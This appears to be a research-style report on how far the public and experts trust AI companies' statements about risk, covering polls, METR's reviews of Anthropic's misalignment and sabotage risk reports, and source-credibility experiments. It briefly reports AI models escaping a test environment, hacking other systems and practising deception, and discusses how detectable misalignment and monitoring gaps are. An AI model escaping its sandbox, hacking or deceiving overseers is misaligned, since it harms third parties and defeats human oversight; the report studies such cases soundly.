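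The accord doesn't rely entirely on the companies' word, but it leaves them a lot of control. A company can withdraw without breaking the law, and its own board judges the results. The auditor checks the company's controls, which is a narrower task than checking whether its public statements about risk are true.

Illinois has gone further. A state law signed in July will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three arrangements involve someone from outside the company, but they differ in whether the company can refuse, and the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the checking.

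The Illinois law is stronger evidence of what legislators want than the SAFE AI Act, because the Illinois law passed, while the SAFE AI Act is a published draft, which commits nobody to much. Neither proves that its supporters think AI companies lie. Governments also require audits of honest firms' accounts, and a politician might support outside testing of AI only because it is popular with voters.

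The accord is equally weak evidence that the Trump administration believes what the companies say about risk. Trump has made AI central to his economic plans and wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so he had reason to avoid new rules whatever he thought of the executives. Three and a half months earlier, his Commerce Department had rejected Anthropic's assurances about two models and imposed export controls that led the company to switch the models off. That decision is better evidence than the accord of how far officials trust a company, because they considered a specific safety claim and acted against it. But they were already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its AI, and they might have believed the same assurance from another company.

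## What AI experts think of company statements

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the American public, but they are nearly as likely to doubt that companies will develop and use it responsibly. Like most polls of the public, surveys of experts have asked about companies' conduct rather than whether experts believe what companies say. A few specialists have examined particular risk statements. In October 2026, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but they found its argument for this far from adequate.

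### Who counts as an expert

There is no register of AI experts, so researchers have to decide whom to invite to their surveys. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) invited only people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

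Most of these experts do not specialise in the dangers of AI. Only 15% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, an answer meant for those who had worked on it. Someone who uses AI to improve medical scans could count as an expert in either survey without having read a company's risk report.

The mix of employers in a sample can also decide the result. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The figure for all experts was 55%. If everyone had belonged to one of these two groups, the share of academics, *w*, would have to satisfy

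60w + 39(1 − w) = 55,

which makes *w* about 76%. With the proportions reversed, only 44% of the experts would have lacked confidence, and a majority would have become a minority without anyone changing their mind. The calculation is rough, because the overall figure also includes people who work for the government or non-profits, or for themselves.

McClain and colleagues found respondents' email addresses through public information and a search service, which probably made academics easier to reach. They did not weight the answers, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. They say the results represent only the experts who responded.

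### Confidence in companies and government

The survey of 1,013 experts living in the United States ran from August to October 2024. McClain and colleagues compared it with an August survey of 5,410 adults from Pew's random-sample panel.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
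| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but the share who lacked confidence in companies was only 4 points lower among experts. This suggests that public distrust of companies isn't just fear of an unfamiliar technology. One expert at a private company told the researchers that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but don't give it much weight when deciding what to build and how fast to release it.

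The question covered all US companies that develop or use AI, including banks and hospital chains. The 45% of experts who did not report low confidence may include some who were unsure. The survey is two years old, so it doesn't measure what experts think of the warnings and safety reports that AI companies have published since.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

Zhang and colleagues' survey is older still, from September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 answered at least part of it. Each respondent imagined that each of five randomly chosen organisations was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and rated how far they would trust it to do so in the public's best interests. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal), and a slider allowed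 values in between.

Technology companies received an average trust score of about 0.98 from the researchers and about 1.33 from the US public in the 2018 comparison survey. Both scores are closer to "not too much" than to "a fair amount". The researchers seem to have trusted the companies less, but the two groups answered different questions.

The public rated "tech companies" as a category, while the researchers rated individual firms, and the researchers' score is the average of those ratings. The firms included Facebook and three Chinese companies, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, all of which got low ratings. A researcher who gave OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft 1.5 each and the other four 0.5 would have an average of 1.0, even if they would have given "tech companies" 1.5. The American public also had more confidence in tech companies in general than in most of the firms it rated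 by name.

The public also answered questions about its confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI, which may have made people think of a firm making a product, whereas the researchers had to imagine a firm with great influence over advanced AI. The researchers worked in many countries, while the public sample was American. The gap of 0.35 is therefore poor evidence that experts trusted companies less than the public did.

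Comparisons among the researchers' answers are safer. They rated non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations above 2. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, got 1.89, almost twice the average for individual companies. Researchers seem to have been more comfortable with companies working alongside others than alone, like the Americans who preferred shared industry rules to each firm's own.

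People who answered the survey were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't. If company staff had more confidence in companies than university staff did at the time, as was the case in 2024, a higher response rate would probably have raised the 0.98 figure.

### The University College London survey

In a larger survey, University College London questioned 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The researchers' most common worries were misinformation (77%) and the use of personal data without consent (65%).

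Those results concern AI rather than the companies. On one question, 25% of respondents working in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators.

Some results bear on claims that company leaders often make. About half the researchers (51%) agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as good as people at most tasks, though the question set no date. Four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. The survey team complained that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, drown out the range of views among researchers. This was the team's opinion, not a finding about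 whom researchers believe. But the results do show that researchers disagree about how fast to develop AI, so a chief executive who says "AI experts agree" on the pace is wrong.

### How METR judged Anthropic's claim

An expert who assesses a specific claim can give a more detailed judgment than a survey answer allows. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report from ai.rud.is, points out that the company had previously rated it "very low". Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they found the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

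The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic made several separate arguments for its conclusion. In its eight numbered claims, Anthropic says, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both capable enough and misaligned, and safeguards that fail. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

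The table uses invented numbers to show why the reason for agreeing matters. Each probability assumes that the conditions to its left hold, and multiplying the three gives the risk.

| Who is estimating, and for which model | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer, current model | 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% |
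| Company, stronger model | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer, stronger model | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The company and the reviewer might both call the current risk low, although the reviewer's estimate is 40 times higher. For a stronger model, the same 40-fold gap could mean that the company estimates the risk at 0.5% and the reviewer at 20%. An expert who accepts the company's reassurance this year may therefore reject the same reassurance next year.

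Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a reviewer starts with a probability *p* that a model is misaligned, and the company's tests would catch such a model with probability *d*, then after a clean result the probability is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd),

assuming the tests never raise a false alarm. With *p* at 10%, a test that catches 95% of misaligned models brings the probability down to about 0.6%. A test that catches only half of them leaves it at about 5%. A company can report truthfully that it looked and found nothing, and an expert can believe every word without being much reassured.

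METR had reached mixed verdicts on Anthropic's reports before. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that the same model, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. A survey that asked only whether experts agreed with the company's conclusion would have missed most of METR's assessment.

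### Trusting the company and accepting the claim

METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of what they thought the models could do. A reviewer could therefore agree that the risk is low without trusting what the company says.

An honest company can also be wrong. Ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. If the company had said during those months that the filter was working everywhere, it would have been sincere but mistaken, and distrusting its motives would not have helped anyone find the gap.

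When experts can't check a claim, they judge it by the company's record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Calvin complained, among other things, about Anthropic's letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked into strangers' systems. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that explanation. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed to safety measures that had lost it business, such as delaying its Mythos model. Actions that lose a company business are better evidence of sincerity than words, since a company that only wanted to look careful would choose something less expensive. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks that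 in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did.

Even specialists who check a company's claims have to trust somebody. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, so they had to take many of its facts on trust. METR had much more evidence for its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

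Outsiders who accept those conclusions are therefore mostly trusting METR. They need some faith in its judgement as well as its honesty, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Experts with ties to the companies

A common objection to this evidence is that many of the experts work for AI companies, and others used to or hope to. They may go easy on a company without meaning to, because they like their colleagues or want to think well of their own work.

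McClain and colleagues' survey found a 21-point gap between academic and industry experts, as this objection predicts. But people who already trust companies may be more willing to join them, and insiders may have seen careful safety work that outsiders haven't. The industry experts don't seem to be more trusting in general, since the two groups had similar confidence in the government. All three explanations remain possible, and to separate them, researchers would have to question the same experts before and after they changed jobs. If confidence rose only after people joined a company, working there probably changed their minds, though possibly by showing them better evidence.

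Even if bias explained the whole gap between industry and academic experts, the overall result would change little. If the industry experts had answered as the academics did, about 60% of experts would have lacked confidence instead of 55%, almost exactly the public's figure. The academics' answers could also be biased, since some take company money or hope for a company job, and the survey's split by employer can't reveal that. An expert's employer mattered less on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers in how openly they thought scientists should share their work.

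Some experts who have worked at AI companies also warn about the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a public warning from a senior member of Anthropic's staff. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to put too little effort into safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed privately about the decision to raise the risk level in the August report. These cases show that some employees dissent, but not how many, because those who speak out are self-selected.

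Benton left Anthropic to join METR, so the objection also applies to evaluators. A former employee knows where to look for problems, but may also find it harder to condemn old colleagues. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm could not normally audit it, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any powers it has.

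Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions deal with money, while much of Gyges' argument is about friendships and power.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's arguments is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But in March, October and November it agreed with the company that the risk was low or very low. We would expect it to agree if the risk was low, but also if its reviewers shared the company's blind spots. Anthropic could help settle the matter by giving the same private evidence to a second team with no social or professional ties to AI companies, and letting each team publish its conclusions before seeing the other's.

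## Testing whether the source changes what people believe

Polls can show that people distrust AI companies and fear AI, but not whether anything a company said made them more or less afraid. To test that, researchers need a source experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups the same message from different speakers and compare what the groups then believe. Psychologists have run such experiments since the middle of the twentieth century and found that trusted speakers change more minds, but that even distrusted speakers can persuade people when they argue against their own interest. No published experiment appears to have used an AI company as the speaker, so most of the evidence on how these companies' warnings and reassurances affect people comes from research on other subjects.

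### Fear without trust

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About as many were worried about the threat to human survival that some of those leaders describe.

For a Politico poll from the same month, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. When asked about the danger itself, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with 17% saying it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% calling the risk significant and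 26% calling it moderate.

If half the public thinks the leaders are sincere and 63% see at least a moderate risk, then at least 13% see that risk without having said that the leaders believe in it. Their fear may come from another source, or they may think that a sales pitch can be true.

The poll doesn't show that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", as Landymore (2026) concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Respondents may think AI leaders are sincere without thinking they are right, and those who agree with them may have held the same view before hearing them speak. Some respondents were probably also reacting to that week's news. Days before the poll, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about AI, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. The poll's stated margin of error, 2.2 points,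 is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of this size, so it makes no allowance for weighting.

### Statements against interest

A car dealer who points out a fault in a car is more believable than one who praises it, because the dealer loses money by admitting the fault. Warnings from AI companies may work the same way. If so, people could distrust the companies in general and still take their warnings seriously.

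Hovland and Weiss ran the classic source experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They asked Yale students for their opinions on four topics, and five days later had them read an article on each. Every article named a source at the end. Some students saw a source that most of the class trusted, and others saw the same article with a source that most of the class did not trust. The students then answered questions about the topics, with no mention of the sources. The table shows the share of students who moved towards the article's position, minus the share who moved away from it.

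| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-market picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Building atomic submarines | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
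| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 81.5% of factual questions correctly compared with 84%. They learned the facts in *Pravda* but did not change their opinions because of them. If people treat AI companies the same way, a survey could find that they remember a safety report well but are no more reassured than before.

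Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the single reversal, on cinemas, may be due to chance. The effect also faded. By the third session, four weeks after the reading, students tended to have stopped connecting the claims with the people who made them, and they had become less sceptical. Later researchers often failed to find that distrusted sources became more persuasive with time. Still, a source experiment that questions people only once, a minute after they read the message, will probably overstate how long the speaker's name matters.

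Hovland and Weiss chose sources that people trusted or distrusted in general. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams varied what the speaker stood to gain. Students read the views of a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded few students when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was as persuasive as the prosecutor.

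In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Eagly, Wood and Chaiken had people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting business. The speech was more persuasive when readers had reason to expect him to take the opposite position, for instance because he was speaking to supporters of business. They distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect, which are reporting bias, when speakers know the truth but shade it for advantage, and knowledge bias, when speakers honestly hold a slanted view because of their background.

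A warning that hurts a company's sales should reduce suspicion of reporting bias. It does less to reduce suspicion of knowledge bias, since someone who has spent ten years thinking about AI catastrophes may sincerely overestimate the danger. Politico's question about whether leaders believe their warnings covers only reporting bias, which is another reason not to read the result as evidence that respondents believe in the danger themselves.

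### The hype objection

All this assumes that a warning goes against the company's interest, but many critics think it serves that interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". A hypocrite can still be right, as a smoker is when telling other people to quit, but someone who hears marketing has no reason to treat the warning as evidence.

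The same warning can seem to harm a company or to promote it, as reactions to a resignation in September 2026 showed. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, made weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. So whether a warning counts as a statement against interest depends on what the listener thinks investors and customers want to hear.

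Some critics think the warnings are aimed at politicians. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which called for more research whenever evidence of harm threatened to bring regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about distant catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and to make their companies seem the only ones able to control what they have built. Kayser-Bril points out that in September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised voluntary rules, and that she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

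That sequence doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law. The EU still passed binding rules in 2024, and companies had lobbied on many other grounds. But many Americans share the suspicion. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's proposals for regulation were mainly for its own benefit.

Other facts count against the hype objection. If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, every company that profits from AI would have a reason to issue them, yet Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have long dismissed such fears. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before it had a product to sell, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A critic could reply that a young company gains more than an established one from seeming to hold a dangerous secret, and that fear of AI helped OpenAI attract its first money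 and staff.

Even some critics don't think the executives are lying. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called an earlier warning from the industry "a form of bluffing", but his overall view, as reported in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, was that most of those behind it mean well. An executive can be truly afraid and also see that talking about the fear is good for business.

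### How far a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, shows how much the suspicion of hype matters. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's technology is seriously dangerous. The listener also thinks that the company would issue a warning in 30% of cases where the technology is dangerous and in 10% of cases where it is safe, and would otherwise say that it is safe. After a warning, the probability of danger is

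(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%.

A second listener has the same starting belief but suspects hype, and thinks that the company would warn in 25% of safe cases. For this listener, the probability after a warning is

(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 23%.

| What the listener thinks of the company | Before | After a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely warns without cause (10% of safe cases) | 20% | 43% | 16% |
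| Often warns without cause (25% of safe cases) | 20% | 23% | 19% |

The suspicious listener learns almost nothing from the warning and keeps roughly the same beliefs as before, rather than concluding that AI is safe. This could explain why people who dismiss the warnings as marketing are still afraid, if they were afraid already.

Reassurances change little even for the first listener, whose estimate falls only from 20% to 16%. That listener expects the company to offer reassurance most of the time, whether or not the product is safe, so hearing one is no surprise. So if an experiment found a large effect for warnings and a small one for reassurances, that would not prove that people think the company lies when it says its product is safe.

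An average can also hide differences between people. If half the public resembled the first listener and half the second, a warning would raise the average belief from 20% to 33%. A pollster who saw only that average might conclude that everyone was moderately persuaded, when half the people had barely changed their minds. Asking people before the experiment whether they think companies exaggerate the danger would help separate the two groups.

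### Designing a source experiment

Comparing people's views before and after they hear a warning doesn't show whether its source affected them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares himself, whose non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

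The talk probably changed some minds. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants. Above all, there was only one speaker, so the results can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the person making it. A source experiment would need a second audience, chosen at random, to hear the same talk from somebody else, such as an AI company's head of safety.

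This is easier to test in an online survey. The researcher writes one warning and one reassurance, then randomly assigns respondents to five groups. Four groups each read one of the two messages, attributed to either an AI company or a university scientist, and the fifth reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same question about how dangerous AI is. That question should not mention the speaker, because people asked whether they "believe OpenAI" may report their opinion of OpenAI.

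The table shows what such an experiment might find, again with invented numbers. Each figure is the share of a group who say advanced AI is seriously dangerous. In the group that read nothing, 50% say so.

| Speaker | After a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| University scientist | 60% | 40% |
| AI company | 58% | 48% |

The scientist moves opinion by 10 points in either direction. The company's warning moves it by 8 points, but its reassurance moves it by only 2. A result like this would support the theory about statements against interest. If the company's warning had moved opinion as little as its reassurance, the hype objection would look stronger.

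Researchers often invent quotations for such studies, which means deceiving participants about what a real company said. Studies of AI risk may be able to avoid this, because both company heads and academics such as Yoshua Bengio signed the May 2023 statement that compared the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher could truthfully tell one group that company heads signed it and another that academics did. However, some participants will have heard of the statement and know who else signed it.

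The groups have to be large. To have a chance of 80% (the experiment's "power") of detecting a true difference of *d* between two groups near 50%, using the usual 95% confidence standard, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/d²

people. For a 5-point difference, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 1,570. A 10-point difference needs only about 390 per group. A typical national poll of 1,000 people, split in two, would therefore miss most 5-point effects, and its failure to find one would say little.

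Testing whether a company loses more persuasiveness on reassurances than on warnings takes even more people, because the comparison involves four groups and each adds random error. In the invented example, the company's warnings are 2 points less persuasive than the scientist's, and its reassurances are 8 points less persuasive. Detecting the 6-point difference between those gaps with 80% power would take about 2,180 people per group, or about 8,700 in total.

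If some respondents don't pay attention, the study needs even more people. If a tenth of them don't read the message, a 5-point effect shrinks to 4.5 points, and each group needs about 1,940 people. Researchers can check at the end whether people remember who was speaking, but dropping those who don't could make the groups no longer comparable, because a famous company's name may be easier to remember than a professor's.

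### Experiments on messages about AI

The closest published experiment on AI is about its environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts, which described AI as good or bad for the environment and came from a scientist or a news outlet. Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5.

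| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes from the control group. Responses depended heavily on the content of the message and hardly at all on the messenger. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people liked the idea of an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

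People might still respond differently to OpenAI than to a professor. Neither messenger stood to gain from the answer, and both versions relied on scientific authority, since the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. The subject was also less alarming than human extinction. But the result is a reason not to assume that people disbelieve what companies say just because they rate them low in polls. People who know little about a subject may simply accept what they read.

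Bad news about AI's energy use also made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on the same kind of scale. Good news had no clear effect on that question. If company statements work similarly, a warning about one danger could make people think worse of AI as a whole, and a reassurance would not undo that.

Some experiments on sources measure support for laws instead of belief. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models in a representative American survey. They mainly measured support for regulating AI. An industry warning could increase that support because people believed it, or because it convinced them that the industry was out of control, so a study like this needs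 a separate question about the danger.

Focus groups provide some evidence on how people respond to the names of actual AI executives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment, hacked others and practised deception, known as the Hugging Face incident. This was much more persuasive, and most participants had not heard of the incident.

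The two rounds are weak evidence that an event persuades people better than an executive's word, because their scripts also differed in other ways. The second round added an acknowledgment that the subject sounds like science fiction, and replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Participants were not randomly assigned to the scripts, and focus groups are too small to measure a difference precisely. Engagious was also looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, and it found that participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

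The conservatives' reaction is also hard to interpret because they might have distrusted the executives as businessmen, disliked these three in particular, or found the danger itself implausible. Repeating the first script with three university scientists instead of the executives would help distinguish these explanations.

### Audits and funding disclosures

Outside checks might make a company's reassurance more believable. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors without conflicts of interest have better incentives than companies to be accurate, because their whole reputation depends on it. Whether people respond to an audit depends on what they think the auditor would do with bad news.

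In the earlier Bayesian example, the trusting listener put the danger at 16% after a reassurance. Suppose an auditor then confirms the reassurance, and the listener expects auditors to confirm 90% of true reassurances and 30% of false ones. The listener's estimate falls to about 6%. If the listener instead suspects that the company influences the auditor, and expects it to confirm 80% of false reassurances, the audit barely changes the estimate, which falls only to about 15%.

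Research suggests that certification labels and seals don't always increase trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, reviews earlier work on certification. In a 2024 experiment, labels certifying AI systems had no effect on trust, perhaps because people don't know what such labels mean. Seals on shopping websites did raise trust. About 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said that professional designations were very important in choosing a financial adviser. Both that figure and the large majorities in favor of independent testing of AI reflect only stated preferences.

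An experiment on AI audits could again use true statements. One group could read only Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment in its models is low. A second could also read that METR agreed. A third should read the same and also learn that METR found Anthropic's argument far from adequate, since leaving that out would make the audit look more favourable than it was. The third group might end up less reassured than the first, which would mean that an honest audit had lowered confidence in a true conclusion.

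Medical research offers better evidence on how readers react when they learn who paid for a study. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying each trial's quality and funding. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a pharmaceutical company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had funded it. They marked down rigorous trials for industry funding about as much as weak ones.

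If readers of AI safety reports behave the same way, a company could improve its testing without reducing the distrust that comes from having done the testing itself. The comparison is closest for reassurances, because a favourable drug trial helps the company that paid for it. The comparison doesn't show how readers would treat warnings. Doctors are also trained to read trials and know of past scandals in the drug industry, while most people who hear about an AI safety report never see its methods. And an AI company usually tests its own model instead of paying a university to do it, which might make readers distrust the results more.

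Experiments on food research suggest that adding respectable partners does not easily remove suspicion of a company's involvement. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships*, Besley and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to judge research partnerships on the health risks of food. People thought worse of partnerships that included the food company Kellogg's, and adding other kinds of partner did little to help. An AI company that tests its models jointly with a university or non-profit might get less credit than it hopes. An auditor that works separately and publishes its own conclusions may do better, but these studies did not test that.

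### Statements that cost the company something

A company can also back up a warning by giving something up, which economists call a costly signal. Suppose a company would both warn and delay a profitable product in 20% of dangerous cases, but in only 2% of safe ones. Starting from the same 20% belief in danger, hearing of the warning and the delay raises it to

(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 71%,

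compared with 43% for a warning alone.

AI executives are easy to criticize when they call for caution but give nothing up. In March 2023 several of them, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, and Kayser-Bril points out that none of them kept to it. Even when a company does make a sacrifice, it can seem to have given up less than it did, or to have acted less voluntarily, as Mowshowitz's doubts about Anthropic's sacrifices show.

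A simple experiment would give one group a company's warning and a second group the same warning with the news that the company had postponed its product and lost $500 million in sales. If the second group became more worried, the delay might have convinced them that the company was sincere, or they might have taken it as evidence that the product was dangerous. To separate these explanations, a third group could read that a regulator had ordered the same delay after the same warning. That delay would suggest just as much danger, but the company wouldn't have chosen it, so any extra worry in the second group compared with the third would come from the company's willingness to give up the sales.

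The equivalent for a reassurance would be a promise to pay if it proved false. A company that called its model low-risk could accept unlimited legal liability for any disaster the model caused. The promise would be less convincing for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no one could collect if humanity went extinct.

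## Telling whether an event changed trust

The 2026 polls don't show that any one event changed how much Americans trust AI companies. Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about the companies, and the best repeated questions were asked roughly a year apart, which is too long to isolate the effect of a single event. The polls do show that opinion of the people leading AI development had worsened by March 2026, before the security breach, warnings and dismissals that made news in the summer and autumn.

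### Asking the same question again

To measure a change in trust, a pollster has to ask the same population the same question by the same method at least twice. Changing the wording, switching from adults to likely voters, or moving from telephone to web can each shift the result more than most events do. Because of differences in wording, answer options and samples, polls taken within about a year put the share of Americans who trust AI companies anywhere from a quarter to a half.

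To link a change to a particular event, the pollster also needs one reading shortly before it and another soon after.

The longest series on a related question comes from Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup, which ask Americans how far they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with some or a lot of trust rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it then fell to 27%, still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. The question covers any business that uses AI, so a scandal at one AI developer might hardly affect the answers.

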